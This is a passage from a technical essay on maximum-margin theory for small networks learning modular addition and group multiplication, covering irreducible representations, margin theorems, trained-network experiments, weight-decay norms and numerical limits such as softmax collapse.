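The two-neuron sine network uses a single frequency, so its margin is tiny again. Huang and Li normalise the margin using only the output weights, dividing it by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. For $p=71$, the two-neuron network has a normalised margin of about 0.0028. A network with 70 sine neurons, two for each of the 35 frequencies, with all frequencies equally strong, has a normalised margin of at least 0.72. The corresponding network has a normalised margin above 0.7 for any odd $p$ (own calculation).

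Huang and Li prove that if a sine network with at least $2p$ neurons fits $n$ training examples with a normalised margin above a fixed constant, its error on new examples is at most of order $p/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors and regardless of width. Their guarantee for ReLU networks is much weaker because the largest margin they could construct shrinks exponentially with $m$. They attribute the shrinkage to their construction, since the ReLU networks they trained had much larger margins.

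These results show that sine networks with a large margin exist and that a large margin leads to a low error. Other kinds of weights might have an even larger margin, so the results do not describe the maximum-margin solutions of sine networks. The penalty theorem does not apply to sine networks, because scaling a sine neuron's input weights changes its frequencies instead of multiplying its output, so the network is not homogeneous.

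Huang and Li trained wide networks with Muon at different strengths of weight decay. Up to a moderate strength, more weight decay led to larger normalised margins and higher test accuracy. Beyond that, even training accuracy fell. They measured the margin that 99.5% of the training examples exceed, because a few outliers often determined the minimum margin. This measure is more stable than the minimum margin used in the theorems, but it can be large even when a few examples have small or negative margins.

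## Group composition: neurons built from irreducible representations

In modular addition, adding 1 to an input shifts every wave along the circle, and the order of shifts never matters. Waves cannot describe multiplication in a group such as $S_3$, where order does matter, but matrices can, because their products also depend on order. The third theorem of Morwani and colleagues therefore replaces frequencies with irreducible representations.

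### The representations of $S_3$

The six elements of $S_3$ are the identity, three swaps of two objects, and two shifts that move all three objects in a cycle. A representation $R$ of dimension $d$ assigns each group element $g$ a $d \times d$ matrix $R(g)$ such that $R(a)R(b)=R(ab)$.

$S_3$ has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns −1 to the swaps and +1 to the other three elements, which fits the multiplication because two swaps in a row make a shift or the identity. The standard representation comes from placing the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A shift rotates the triangle by 120 or 240 degrees, a swap reflects it, and the representation assigns each element the $2\times 2$ matrix of its movement.

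The character $\chi_R(g)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R(g)$.

| Representation | Dimension | Identity | Each of the 3 swaps | Each of the 2 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

All swaps have the same characters, and so do both shifts. Such a set of elements is called a conjugacy class. In the group $S_n$ of rearrangements of $n$ objects, two elements belong to the same class if they move the objects in cycles of the same lengths.

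Each matrix entry gives a list of six numbers, one per group element. The standard representation has four such lists, and the other two irreducible representations have one each. In general, the squares of the dimensions of a group's irreducible representations add up to the size of the group. If the corner of the first object lies on the first axis, the upper left entry of the standard matrix is 1 for the two elements that leave the first object in place and −½ for the other four.

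The six lists are orthogonal, so every list of six weights is a unique linear combination of them. They serve the same purpose as the waves in modular addition. A neuron lies in a representation if its lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all linear combinations of lists from that representation.

### How matrices produce scores

In February 2023, several months before the theorem, Chughtai and colleagues described how a network can multiply group elements with these matrices. It looks up $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

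$$\operatorname{tr}\big(R(a)R(b)R(c)^{-1}\big)=\chi_R(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The element $abc^{-1}$ is the identity exactly when $c$ is the correct answer. A character is never larger than $d$, and it equals $d$ only if the matrix is the identity matrix, so no wrong answer can score higher than the correct one.

With the standard representation of $S_3$, the correct answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0, and two score −1. The sign representation alone cannot solve the task, because it gives the correct answer and two wrong ones a score of 1. For addition mod $p$, the character of a rotation is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is the cosine score from before.

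Adding up the characters of all non-trivial representations, each multiplied by its dimension, gives every wrong answer the same score. In $S_3$, the correct answer gets $1+2\times2=5$. A wrong answer gets $-1+0=-1$ if $abc^{-1}$ is a swap and $1-2=-1$ if it is a shift. In any finite group $G$ with $|G|$ elements, the correct answer gets $|G|-1$ and every wrong answer gets $-1$.

### The theorem

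The theorem concerns the quadratic network on the full multiplication table of a group whose irreducible representations are all real. It has two further conditions. The network needs at least $2\sum_R d_R^3$ neurons, and for every class $C$ other than the identity,

$$\sum_{R} d_R^{1.5}\,\chi_R(C)<0 .$$

Both sums run over the non-trivial irreducible representations. Under these conditions, the largest normalised $L_{2,3}$ margin is

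$$\gamma^*=\frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_R d_R^{2.5}} .$$

In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron lies in a single non-trivial representation, and each non-trivial representation has at least one neuron.

### Why the wrong answers need unequal weights

The proof starts like the one for addition. The terms $u_a^2w_c$ and $v_b^2w_c$ average to zero, and the remaining product $2u_av_bw_c$ connects each representation only with itself. Let $\tau_g$ be the weight of the wrong answer $c$ for which $abc^{-1}=g$. For a neuron of length 1 in a representation of dimension $d$, the largest possible average class-weighted margin is

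$$\frac{2}{(3|G|)^{3/2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\Big(1-\sum_{g\ne e}\tau_g\,\frac{\chi_R(g)}{d}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the identity. Dividing a neuron's power between two representations lowers the average, as it did for two frequencies.

Equal weights on all wrong answers were enough for addition. For group composition, they make the bracket the same for every non-trivial representation, so the representations differ only in the factor $1/\sqrt d$. In $S_3$, the best sign neuron would have an average of 0.0314 and the best standard neuron 0.0222 (own calculation). Only sign neurons would be optimal, but a network of them cannot solve the task. The 12-hour clock had a similar problem with frequency 6.

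Morwani and colleagues choose the weights so that all non-trivial representations tie:

$$\tau_g=-\frac{\sum_R d_R^{1.5}\chi_R(g)}{\sum_R d_R^{2.5}} .$$

Their lemma omits the minus sign from this formula. Without it, the weights would be negative. The condition on the characters ensures that every weight is positive.

The condition holds in $S_3$ because the sum is −1 for swaps and $1-2^{1.5}\approx-1.83$ for 3-cycles. Since $\sum_R d_R^{2.5}$ is 6.66, each of the three wrong answers that differ from the correct one by a swap gets weight 0.150, and each of the other two gets 0.275. With these weights, the best neuron for the sign representation and the best neuron for the standard representation both have an average margin of 0.0236, which is $\gamma^*$ (own calculation).

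The proof also shows more than the theorem states about the optimal neurons. Equality in its estimates requires the lists to have the form

$$u_g= x\cdot R(g)\,y,\qquad v_g= y\cdot R(g)\,z,\qquad w_g= x\cdot R(g)\,z$$

up to a common factor, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are vectors of length 1 with $d$ entries. This replaces the condition $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ on the phases. Any choice of $x$, $y$ and $z$ gives the same average margin. In $S_3$, if all three vectors point along the first axis, each list is 0.333 for the two elements that leave the first object in place and −0.167 for the other four (own calculation).

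### Building the network for $S_3$

As for parity and addition, the proof combines optimal neurons to even out the margins. For rotations and reflections, the inverse of a matrix is its transpose, and therefore

$$\chi_R(abc^{-1})=\sum_{i,j,k}R(a)_{ij}\,R(b)_{jk}\,R(c)_{ik}.$$

This is a sum of $d^3$ products. As in modular addition, two quadratic neurons compute each product. $S_3$ therefore needs 2 neurons for the sign representation and 16 for the standard one, which gives the theorem's width of 18.

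The neurons' lengths set how much each representation counts. Each character must be multiplied by its representation's dimension so that all wrong answers score the same. At norm 1, the correct answer then scores 0.0197 and every wrong answer −0.0039, so the margin is 0.0236. The memorising network's margin on the same table is 0.0107, less than half that (own calculation).

For addition, every frequency has the same share of the total cubed neuron length. Here a representation's share is proportional to $d^{2.5}$, so the sign representation has 15% and the standard one has 85%. Every maximum-margin network has these shares, by the same comparison of scores used to show that every frequency must appear (own calculation).

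### $S_5$ barely meets the condition

$S_5$ has 120 elements and six non-trivial irreducible representations: the sign, the standard representation and its product with the sign (both of dimension 4), two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The table gives the sum in the condition for each kind of element (own calculation).

| Elements of $S_5$ | Number | Sum in the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, four-cycles, and swaps combined with a three-cycle | 60 | −1 |
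| Pairs of separate swaps | 15 | −6.03 |
| Three-cycles | 20 | −5.36 |
| Five-cycles | 24 | −0.30 |

For five-cycles the sum is $1-8-8+6^{1.5}$, where the six-dimensional representation's term nearly cancels the others. The characters come from Morwani and colleagues' table, which swaps the names of the two four-dimensional representations. The swap does not affect the sums, because both representations have the same dimension.

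The theorem requires 1,190 neurons for $S_5$, and the largest margin is about $1.33\times10^{-4}$. The memorising network reaches $2.7\times10^{-5}$, about a fifth of the maximum (own calculation).

### Beyond $S_5$

For the symmetric groups, the condition holds only up to $S_5$. By my own calculation, the sum in $S_6$ is about +11 for five-cycles and +10 for a four-cycle combined with a swap, so some weights would have to be negative.

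Morwani and colleagues give a more general method for such cases. It selects a subset of the representations and an equally large subset of the classes. One system of linear equations gives weights on the wrong answers that make the selected representations equally good for a single neuron. Another gives strengths for the representations that make the selected classes' scores equal. If all these weights and strengths are non-negative, no omitted representation is better for a single neuron, and no omitted class scores higher than the selected ones, then the result is a maximum-margin network. Each neuron still lies in one representation, but not every representation needs to appear.

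The group $S_6$ has ten non-trivial irreducible representations: the sign, four of dimension 5, two of dimension 9, two of dimension 10 and one of dimension 16. In sufficiently wide networks, the largest margin is about $7.3\times10^{-6}$. Every neuron of a network that attains this margin lies in a representation of dimension 5 or 10, and three of these six representations are enough to do so. The sign representation never appears, although every maximum-margin network for $S_5$ contains it. A network that uses all ten representations in proportion to $d^{2.5}$ has a margin about 17% smaller than the largest (own calculation).

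Small groups can fail the condition too. In $A_5$, the 60 elements of $S_5$ with sign +1, the sum is +0.79 for permutations made of two disjoint swaps, and the maximum-margin networks leave out the five-dimensional representation. The group of rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with an odd number of sides always meets the condition. The sum is −1 for reflections and −1.83 for rotations, as in $S_3$, the triangle's group (own calculation).

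### What ReLU networks learned on $S_5$

The networks that Chughtai and colleagues examined in 2023 differ from those in the theorem. An embedding matrix first turns each input's one-hot vector into an embedding of 256 numbers. A second matrix maps both embeddings to 128 ReLU neurons without biases, and the product of the two matrices corresponds to $u$ and $v$. The researchers trained the networks on 40% of the multiplication table for 250,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

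The researchers' main network for $S_5$ matched the theorem's prediction for single neurons. Of the 128 neurons, 7 lay in the sign representation, 119 lay in the standard representation, and 2 were always off. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When they replaced the scores with the approximation built from these characters, the test loss fell by 70%.

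The seven sign neurons are simple enough to interpret directly. Four of them compute a multiple of the product of the two inputs' signs. These four are the ReLU solution for two-bit parity, with the signs of the group elements as the bits.

The standard neurons are less exact, with the products $R(a)R(b)$ explaining only 11.3% of the variance in their activations and terms that depend on one input alone explaining 76.7%. Yet the answer depended only on the products. Removing the one-input terms did not change the loss, but removing the products for the standard representation raised it from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the products for the sign representation raised it to 0.0009.

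Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on $S_6$, $A_5$, two cyclic groups and the symmetry groups of two polygons, with four random seeds each. In the networks without attention, the representations a network used explained on average at least 99% of the variance in its input weights and 93% in its output weights. The theorem covers the two polygon groups and $S_5$, and the theorem on addition covers the cyclic group of 113 elements. Neither covers the cyclic group of 118 elements, $S_6$ or $A_5$ (own calculation), so the concentration on a few representations extends beyond the groups in the theorems.

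### Which representations training selected

The theorem's second prediction, that every non-trivial representation appears, did not hold for these networks. Over 50 random seeds on $S_5$, networks most often used two representations, typically the sign and the standard representation. The table compares how often each representation appeared with the share of the cubed neuron length it must have in a maximum-margin network (own calculation).

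| Representation of $S_5$ | Share at the maximum margin | Use in the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, dimension 1 | 0.4% | among the two most common |
| Standard, dimension 4 | 12.1% | among the two most common |
| Standard times sign, dimension 4 | 12.1% | less often |
| Two of dimension 5 | 21.1% each | less often |
| One of dimension 6 | 33.3% | never |

The representation with the largest predicted share never appeared, and the one with the smallest appeared most reliably. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to be more likely to learn low-dimensional representations, but found only a loose tendency in that direction. They conclude that networks trained on the same task share a family of possible solutions, but that which of these solutions a network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

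The margin explains why the sign and standard representations work well together. In a quadratic network for $S_5$, the standard representation alone reaches 55% of the largest $L_{2,3}$ margin. Its margin is smallest against wrong answers that differ from the correct one by a swap, and the sign representation easily separates the two. Giving sign neurons 6% of the cubed neuron length raises the margin to 78% of the maximum (own calculation). This fits the 2023 networks, in which the sign representation could not solve the task alone but lowered the loss by several orders of magnitude when combined with the standard one.

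However, the margin does not explain why training favored the standard representation over its product with the sign representation. The product alone reaches 83% of the largest margin (own calculation), and Chughtai and colleagues also note that it performs better at a fixed weight norm.

Several differences from the theorem could account for the missing representations. The networks had 128 neurons, not 1,190, and were trained on less than half the table. They used ReLU and ordinary weight decay, which corresponds to a different norm. Chughtai and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the input passes through two matrices before reaching the neurons. Training a product of two matrices favours low rank, and a representation of dimension $d$ needs a rank of $d^2$. The sign and standard representations together need a rank of 17, while all six non-trivial ones need 119.

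Their experiments do not separate these causes, although varying the width from 32 to 256 neurons had no noticeable effect on which representations appeared. The quadratic networks that Morwani and colleagues trained on $S_5$ with the matched norm had more neurons in higher-dimensional representations, as expected from the theorem.

### Representations or cosets

Finding a representation in the weights does not show how the network uses it. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) interprets similar networks through cosets instead. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size. In $S_3$, the identity and the swap of the second and third objects form a subgroup. It has three cosets of two elements each, one for each position where the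 first object can end up.

The two descriptions can apply to the same weights. The standard neuron for $S_3$ described earlier has the value 0.333 on this subgroup and −0.167 on the other four elements. All its weights lie in one representation, and each of its lists distinguishes elements in the subgroup from those outside it. $S_5$ has similar neurons, whose lists have one value on the 24 rearrangements that leave a given object in place and another on the remaining 96.

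The theorem does not favour neurons of this kind. Rotating the vectors $x$, $y$ and $z$ of the $S_3$ neuron by 15 degrees changes each list, before scaling, to 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on the identity and the two shifts, and 0.866, 0 and −0.866 on the swaps. The neuron still lies in the standard representation and has the same average margin, but its lists are no longer constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

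Whole networks have the same freedom. When $x$, $y$ and $z$ each run through the three directions of the triangle's corners, 54 standard neurons produce the standard character, and all of them detect cosets. When they run through two perpendicular directions, at 15 and 105 degrees, 16 neurons produce the same character and none detects cosets. Adding two sign neurons to each network gives both the largest margin (own calculation). The $L_{2,3}$ margin of a quadratic network therefore does not explain any preference trained networks may have for cosets.

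Cosets also appeared in the 2023 experiments on representations. Chughtai and colleagues plotted the input embeddings of a network for $S_5$ in two dimensions, and the points formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup differed from run to run, and they caution that the plotting method is random.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation that aims to unify the two interpretations. They tested this explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on a trained network's accuracy. This is a stricter test than checking whether the weights match a pattern, because it fails if the explanation leaves out something the network needs.

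### Groups that need complex numbers

The theorem excludes groups whose irreducible representations are not all real, including every cyclic group with more than two elements. For addition mod 5, the real irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 9 instead of 5, the size of the group. This happens because the two diagonal entries of a rotation matrix are always equal, so the matrix entries are not linearly independent (own calculation). Addition with an odd modulus has its own theorem, but the other excluded groups do not.

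He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, studied one of them, a group of 21 elements with three representations of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. They trained 512 quadratic neurons on all 441 pairs, first adjusting only the directions of the weight lists and then only the neurons' strengths. The network answered every pair correctly. Each neuron settled on one representation and, because the weights are real, its complex conjugate.

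In a three-dimensional representation, a neuron could use nine independent coefficients for each list, but the trained neurons used only a rank-one combination, which two vectors determine. The equality conditions in Morwani and colleagues' proof require this form for real representations. Using gradient flow, He and colleagues also derive it for every finite group, for the stage when the scores are still small.

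For commutative groups, they prove that all representations appear in the network as a whole. Their result for general groups does not include this. In an experiment on a commutative group with 15 elements, the 512 neurons spread roughly evenly over all seven pairs of non-trivial representations.

For these groups, He and colleagues also calculate what a very wide network outputs after training. Apart from a constant and a common factor, the correct answer $ab$ scores 2, the wrong answers $aa$ and $bb$ score 1, and all others score 0. For addition mod 5 and the pair (3, 4), the correct answer, 2, scores 2, while 1 and 3 score 1, and 0 and 4 score 0.

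The two extra peaks arise when both inputs share a weight list. The output phase is then twice the input phase, and the terms $u_a^2w_c$ and $v_b^2w_c$ add up across neurons instead of cancelling. A maximum-margin network with separate lists, as in the theorem on addition, has no such peaks, because it must give all wrong answers the same score (own calculation).

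## How near trained networks come when the conditions match the theorem

The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained did not meet the theorem's conditions, so they were not a fair test of it. In 2023 Morwani and colleagues trained five networks that met the conditions of their theorems, with polynomial activations, no biases and a penalty on the matched norm.

### The training runs

The table lists the settings, with the width each theorem requires in brackets. The last column gives the margin each theorem predicts (own calculation from the theorems' formulas).

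| Task | Neurons (required) | Penalty strength | Steps | Learning rate, start to end | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 71 | 500 (280) | $10^{-4}$ | 40,000 | 0.05 to 51.2 | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 40 (8) | $10^{-3}$ | 30,000 | 0.1 throughout | 0.607 |
| $S_3$ | 30 (18) | $10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 0.05 to 1638.4 | 0.0236 |
| $S_4$ | 200 (126) | $10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 0.05 to 1638.4 | 0.00208 |
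| $S_5$ | 2,000 (1,190) | $10^{-5}$ | 75,000 | 0.05 to 12.8 | $1.33\times10^{-4}$ |

The penalty uses the $L_{2,3}$ norm for addition and groups and the $L_{2,5}$ norm for parity. Edelman and colleagues report that every gradient step for addition used the full table. The $S_5$ network was trained on random batches of 1,000 of the 14,400 pairs.

Morwani and colleagues call the parity network quartic in their results but quadratic in their list of settings. It must have been quartic, because a quadratic network cannot compute a parity of four bits and the exponent 5 in the penalty matches the degree of a network with activation $x^4$.

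### What the trained networks looked like

In the network for addition mod 71, Morwani and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's input-weight power at its strongest frequency. This share averages about 12% for random starting weights (own calculation). After training, it was almost exactly 100% for every neuron. (It stayed at around 90% in a ReLU network that they trained with an ordinary L2 penalty.) Edelman and colleagues report that the output weights were also pure cosines, with the same frequency as the input weights.

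| Prediction for addition mod 71 | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|
| Normalised margin of $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | Plotted curve approaches this value; no final number |
| All input power in one frequency | Almost exactly 100% for every neuron |
| Same frequency in input and output weights | Yes |
| Phases satisfy $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ | Not reported |
| All 35 frequencies appear | Yes |
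| Equal sum of cubed neuron lengths at each frequency | Only neuron counts, which are close to equal |

Morwani and colleagues mark the predicted margin, $1/(105\sqrt{426})$, on the axis of their margin plot and describe the curve as reaching it asymptotically. Edelman and colleagues show a similar curve for addition mod 23. Neither publication includes a numerical value for the measured margin, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

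For parity, the neurons with the largest norms had the predicted weights, and the margin approached the prediction. In the three group networks, each neuron ended up in a single representation, and higher-dimensional representations had more neurons. The margins again approached the predicted values, but the evidence for this is only plotted curves.

### Which of these results were new

Experiments in early 2023, before the theorem, had already found single-frequency neurons with cosine features, and weights concentrated on irreducible representations. The theorem explains these observations, but they are a weak test of it because they were already known. Its new predictions are the exact size of the largest margin and the presence of every frequency or representation. The second prediction could well have failed, since some earlier networks had used only a few frequencies or representations.

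All 35 frequencies appeared in the network for addition mod 71, but this is weak evidence that training tends to maximise the margin, because a network this wide would almost certainly cover them all by chance. If each of the 500 neurons had settled on a frequency at random, for example the one its starting weights happened to favour, there would be about 14 neurons per frequency, and the chance that any frequency was missing would be about 1 in 56,000 (own calculation).

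The size of the margin is a sharper test. If neurons had equal norms and random frequencies, some frequencies would be stronger than others, and the margin would typically be about 7% below the maximum. Leaving out one frequency would lower the margin by 3%, and a phase error of 10 degrees in every neuron would lower it by 1.5% (own calculation). A final margin within 1% of the prediction would be good evidence that the network covers all frequencies, with balanced strengths and correct phases. The published curves suggest the margin came this close, but a printed value would have settled whether it did.

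The $S_5$ network is even harder to judge. Its maximum-margin solution needs the sign representation, but a network without it can reach 98.7% of the largest margin (own calculation), so the margin curve cannot show whether the trained network had sign neurons. The larger number of neurons in higher-dimensional representations is also ambiguous, because a representation of dimension $d$ has $d^2$ of the 120 basis lists, so random starting weights already have more of their power in the larger representations.

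The strongest result for $S_5$ is that this network learned the six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

### Why a fixed penalty is enough for addition

The theorem that connects training to the largest margin applies as the penalty shrinks to zero, and a larger penalty can favour a network with a smaller margin. The penalty in the mod-71 run was far from negligible, but the symmetry of the addition table explains why the network still had the predicted form.

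Consider a network of single-frequency neurons whose unwanted waves cancel. Its score for the answer $c$ is

$$\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2} r_\zeta\cos\frac{2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where the strength $r_\zeta$ is proportional to the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons with frequency $\zeta$. The multiplications mod $p$ that justified equal weights on the wrong answers also permute the frequencies. Permuting the strengths in this way therefore changes neither the average cross-entropy nor the $L_{2,3}$ norm. Because cross-entropy is convex in the scores, averaging over all these permutations cannot raise the loss, and for a prime $p$ the average gives every frequency the same strength (own calculation).

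For $p=5$, a network with strength 1.5 on frequency 1 and 0.5 on frequency 2 has a cross-entropy of 0.323, and swapping the strengths gives the same value. A network with strength 1 on both frequencies has the same norm but a lower cross-entropy of 0.284 (own calculation).

A second argument covers every network, including those whose neurons mix frequencies. It reuses the class-weighted margin $g'$ with equal weights on the $p-1$ wrong answers. On any example, the cross-entropy is at least $\log(1+(p-1)e^{-g'})$, because an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. This expression is itself convex in $g'$, so the same step works for the average over the table. If $s$ is the sum of all cubed neuron lengths, the average class-weighted margin is at most $\gamma^* s$, which gives

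$$\text{average cross-entropy}\ \ge\ \log\big(1+(p-1)\,e^{-\gamma^* s}\big).$$

Only a maximum-margin solution scaled to size $s$ reaches this bound, so at any penalty strength the best network is either a scaled maximum-margin solution or has zero weights. The penalty determines only the network's size. The same argument works for parity, where there is only one wrong answer (own calculation).

The best weight size in the mod-71 run depends on how the penalty is defined. The paper defines the $L_{2,3}$ norm with a cube root, while Edelman and colleagues define it as the plain sum of cubed lengths. With a penalty of $10^{-4}$ on the plain sum, the best network has a margin of 5.5 before normalisation and gives the correct answer a probability of 78%. With a penalty on the norm itself, the best network has a margin of 13.8. Zero weights would be best if the penalty on the plain sum were above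 about $4.5\times10^{-4}$ (own calculation).

### The penalty matters more for groups

For group composition, the proof needs unequal weights on the wrong answers, and the argument fails. The network with the lowest penalised loss gives each wrong answer a probability proportional to its weight in the proof. In $S_3$, the two wrong answers with the larger weight therefore score 0.60 higher than the other three, however small the penalty is. As the penalty shrinks, all the margins grow, so this fixed difference matters less. With a penalty of $10^{-7}$ on the plain sum, the network's normalised margin is 2% below the maximum (own calculation).

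For $S_5$, the penalty was 100 times stronger and the margin per unit of norm is much smaller. If the $10^{-5}$ penalty applied to the plain sum, the network with the lowest penalised loss would reach 93% of the largest margin and have no neurons in the six-dimensional representation, which holds a third of the cubed neuron length at the maximum margin. If it applied to the norm itself, the lowest-loss network would reach 97% and use every representation (own calculation). The trained network had many neurons in the larger representations, which fits either a penalty on the norm itself or a run that stopped before reaching the minimum. Either way, a small gap between the trained network and the largest margin would be consistent with the theory.

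### What finite time costs

Once the margin is large, each additional unit divides the cross-entropy gradient by about 2.7. Going from a margin of 5 to 15 makes the gradient about 22,000 times smaller (own calculation). At a constant learning rate, training would almost stop long before the margin approached its limit.

Morwani and colleagues compensated by repeatedly doubling the learning rate. For addition mod 71, they doubled it every 1,000 steps for the first 10,000 steps, raising it from 0.05 to 51.2. They doubled it 15 times for $S_3$ and $S_4$, mostly in the first 2,600 steps, and eight times for $S_5$.

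The sum of the learning rates over all steps plays the role of training time in gradient flow. In the mod-71 run, raising the learning rate brought this sum to about 1.6 million, compared with 2,000 if the rate had stayed at 0.05. Reaching the same sum at the starting rate would have taken 32 million steps instead of 40,000. For $S_3$ and $S_4$ the sum is 71 million, or 28,000 times what a constant rate would have given (own calculation).

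The penalty also acts slowly at the starting learning rate. If it applies to the plain sum and the 500 neurons have equal length, the penalty alone would need about 23,000 steps at that rate to shorten a neuron by its full length, compared with 23 steps at a rate of 51.2 (own calculation). The schedule thus let the penalty even out the frequencies' strengths and remove neurons that do not help. Training for the same number of steps with a constant or falling learning rate would probably have ended further from the prediction.

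### Rounding errors late in training

Rounding in computer arithmetic also limits how far the margin can grow. When the correct answer has by far the highest score, the formula for its probability adds a tiny number to 1. In the common 32-bit format, if that number is less than about $6\times10^{-8}$, the sum rounds to 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the gradient for the correct score is exactly 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and argue that it can end the margin maximisation that Lyu and Li describe.

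ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons were trained without weight decay on parts of the addition table mod 113. When the part was large enough, accuracy on the held-out pairs began to rise, but it stopped rising once softmax collapse set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. To test whether the missing gradient was responsible, the gradient for the correct answer was set to zero by hand, and this stopped the improvement in much the same way.

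According to Prieto and colleagues, one of the main roles of weight decay in these experiments is to prevent the rounding errors by limiting weight growth.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) express the limit as a logit margin, which is the correct score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the wrong scores. If all wrong answers score the same, this is the usual margin minus $\log(p-1)$. The gradient for the correct score becomes zero at a logit margin of about 5.5 in 16-bit numbers (bf16), 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit. The gradients for the wrong scores stay nonzero up to far larger margins.

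Weight decay does not always keep the logit margin below the 32-bit limit. Barron and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the addition table mod 31 with AdamW and a weight decay of 1. The margin stops growing when weight decay balances the gradient step, at about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in Adam's denominator. With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ this is 18.4, just above the limit.

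With standard code and 32-bit numbers, the loss therefore spiked repeatedly, and accuracy on the held-out pairs averaged 94%. Barron and colleagues rewrote the formula so that the gradient for the correct score equals minus the sum of the others. The spikes disappeared, accuracy reached 100%, and the logit margin levelled off at 17.9 in all three formats. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising past $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

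The connection between AdamW and the largest absolute weight holds only while $\epsilon$ is negligible compared with the gradients. At the balance point the gradients are smaller than $\epsilon$, and Barron and colleagues note that weight decay then acts like an L2 penalty whose strength is $\epsilon$ times the weight decay coefficient, or $10^{-8}$ in this run.

Morwani and colleagues trained their networks with plain gradient descent, so $\epsilon$ plays no role, but the limit on the logit margin still applies. For addition mod 71, the maximum-margin network at its best size has a logit margin of 1.3 if the penalty is on the plain sum and 9.5 if it is on the norm itself, both well within the 32-bit range. The two values are 12.4 and 18.0 for $S_3$, and 9.9 and 17.2 for $S_4$, so those two runs could have reached the 32-bit limit if the penalty was on the norm itself (own calculation).

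## Ordinary weight decay, other activations and the number of frequencies

Most people train networks with ReLU, L2 weight decay and AdamW. The theorem on addition covers none of these. It assumes a polynomial activation and a penalty on the matched norm, which few people use. He et al. call this $L_{2,3}$ penalty non-standard, and Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, calls it a special regularisation.

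The objection affects the theorem's two main claims differently. The argument that each neuron has one frequency uses the ordinary length of a single neuron's weights, which both norms measure in the same way. The claim that every frequency appears depends on how the norm combines the lengths of different neurons, which L2 and $L_{2,3}$ do differently.

### What L2 charges for extra neurons

Splitting a quadratic neuron into smaller copies with the same total output leaves the $L_{2,3}$ norm unchanged but raises the L2 norm. If a network of norm 1 has $N$ neurons of equal length, its total output under $L_{2,3}$ is 1 for any $N$. Under L2, each neuron has length $N^{-1/2}$, so the total output is $N\cdot N^{-3/2}=N^{-1/2}$. At the same L2 norm, 24 equal neurons therefore produce half the output of six.

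Under L2, it is hard for a missing frequency to enter the network. A new neuron of length $\ell$ takes up $\ell^2$ of the squared norm, so the other neurons must shrink, losing a fraction of about $1.5\,\ell^2$ of their output. The new neuron adds only an amount of order $\ell^3$, which is less than the loss when $\ell$ is small, so adding a tiny neuron of a new frequency always lowers the L2 margin. Under $L_{2,3}$, the gain and the loss both scale like $\ell^3$, and a useful frequency can grow from any size (own calculation).

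The same penalty also disfavours memorisation. For $p=71$, the cosine network with all 35 frequencies has about six times the memorising network's $L_{2,3}$ margin. The ratio rises to about 42 for the L2 margin, because the cosine network needs 210 neurons, at six per frequency, and the memorising network needs 10,082 (own calculation). In a related setting, a quadratic network trained on the squared error, Tian proves that weight decay favours solutions with fewer neurons.

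### All frequencies or only a few: $p=13$

To see how L2 changes the best number of frequencies, take $p=13$, which has six possible frequencies. Suppose each neuron has a single frequency, each frequency in use has the same number of neurons, all neurons have equal norm, and the unwanted waves cancel. For a set of $F$ frequencies, let $D$ be the smallest value, over all wrong answers, of the average of $1-\cos(2\pi\zeta\delta/13)$ over the frequencies $\zeta$ in the set, where $\delta$ is the difference between the wrong answer and the correct one. Up to a common factor, the $L_{2,3}$ margin is $D$ and the L2 margin is $D/\sqrt F$.

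With frequencies 1 and 5, for example, the worst wrong answers are two or three places from the correct one. Their two cosines are 0.568 and 0.121, which average 0.344, so $D=1-0.344=0.656$ and the L2 margin is $0.656/\sqrt2=0.464$. The table shows the best set of each size (own calculation).

| Frequencies in use | Relative L2 margin | Relative $L_{2,3}$ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
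| 1, 5 | 0.464 | 0.656 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.452 | 0.783 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.425 | 0.849 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.405 | 0.906 |
| all six | 0.442 | 1.083 |

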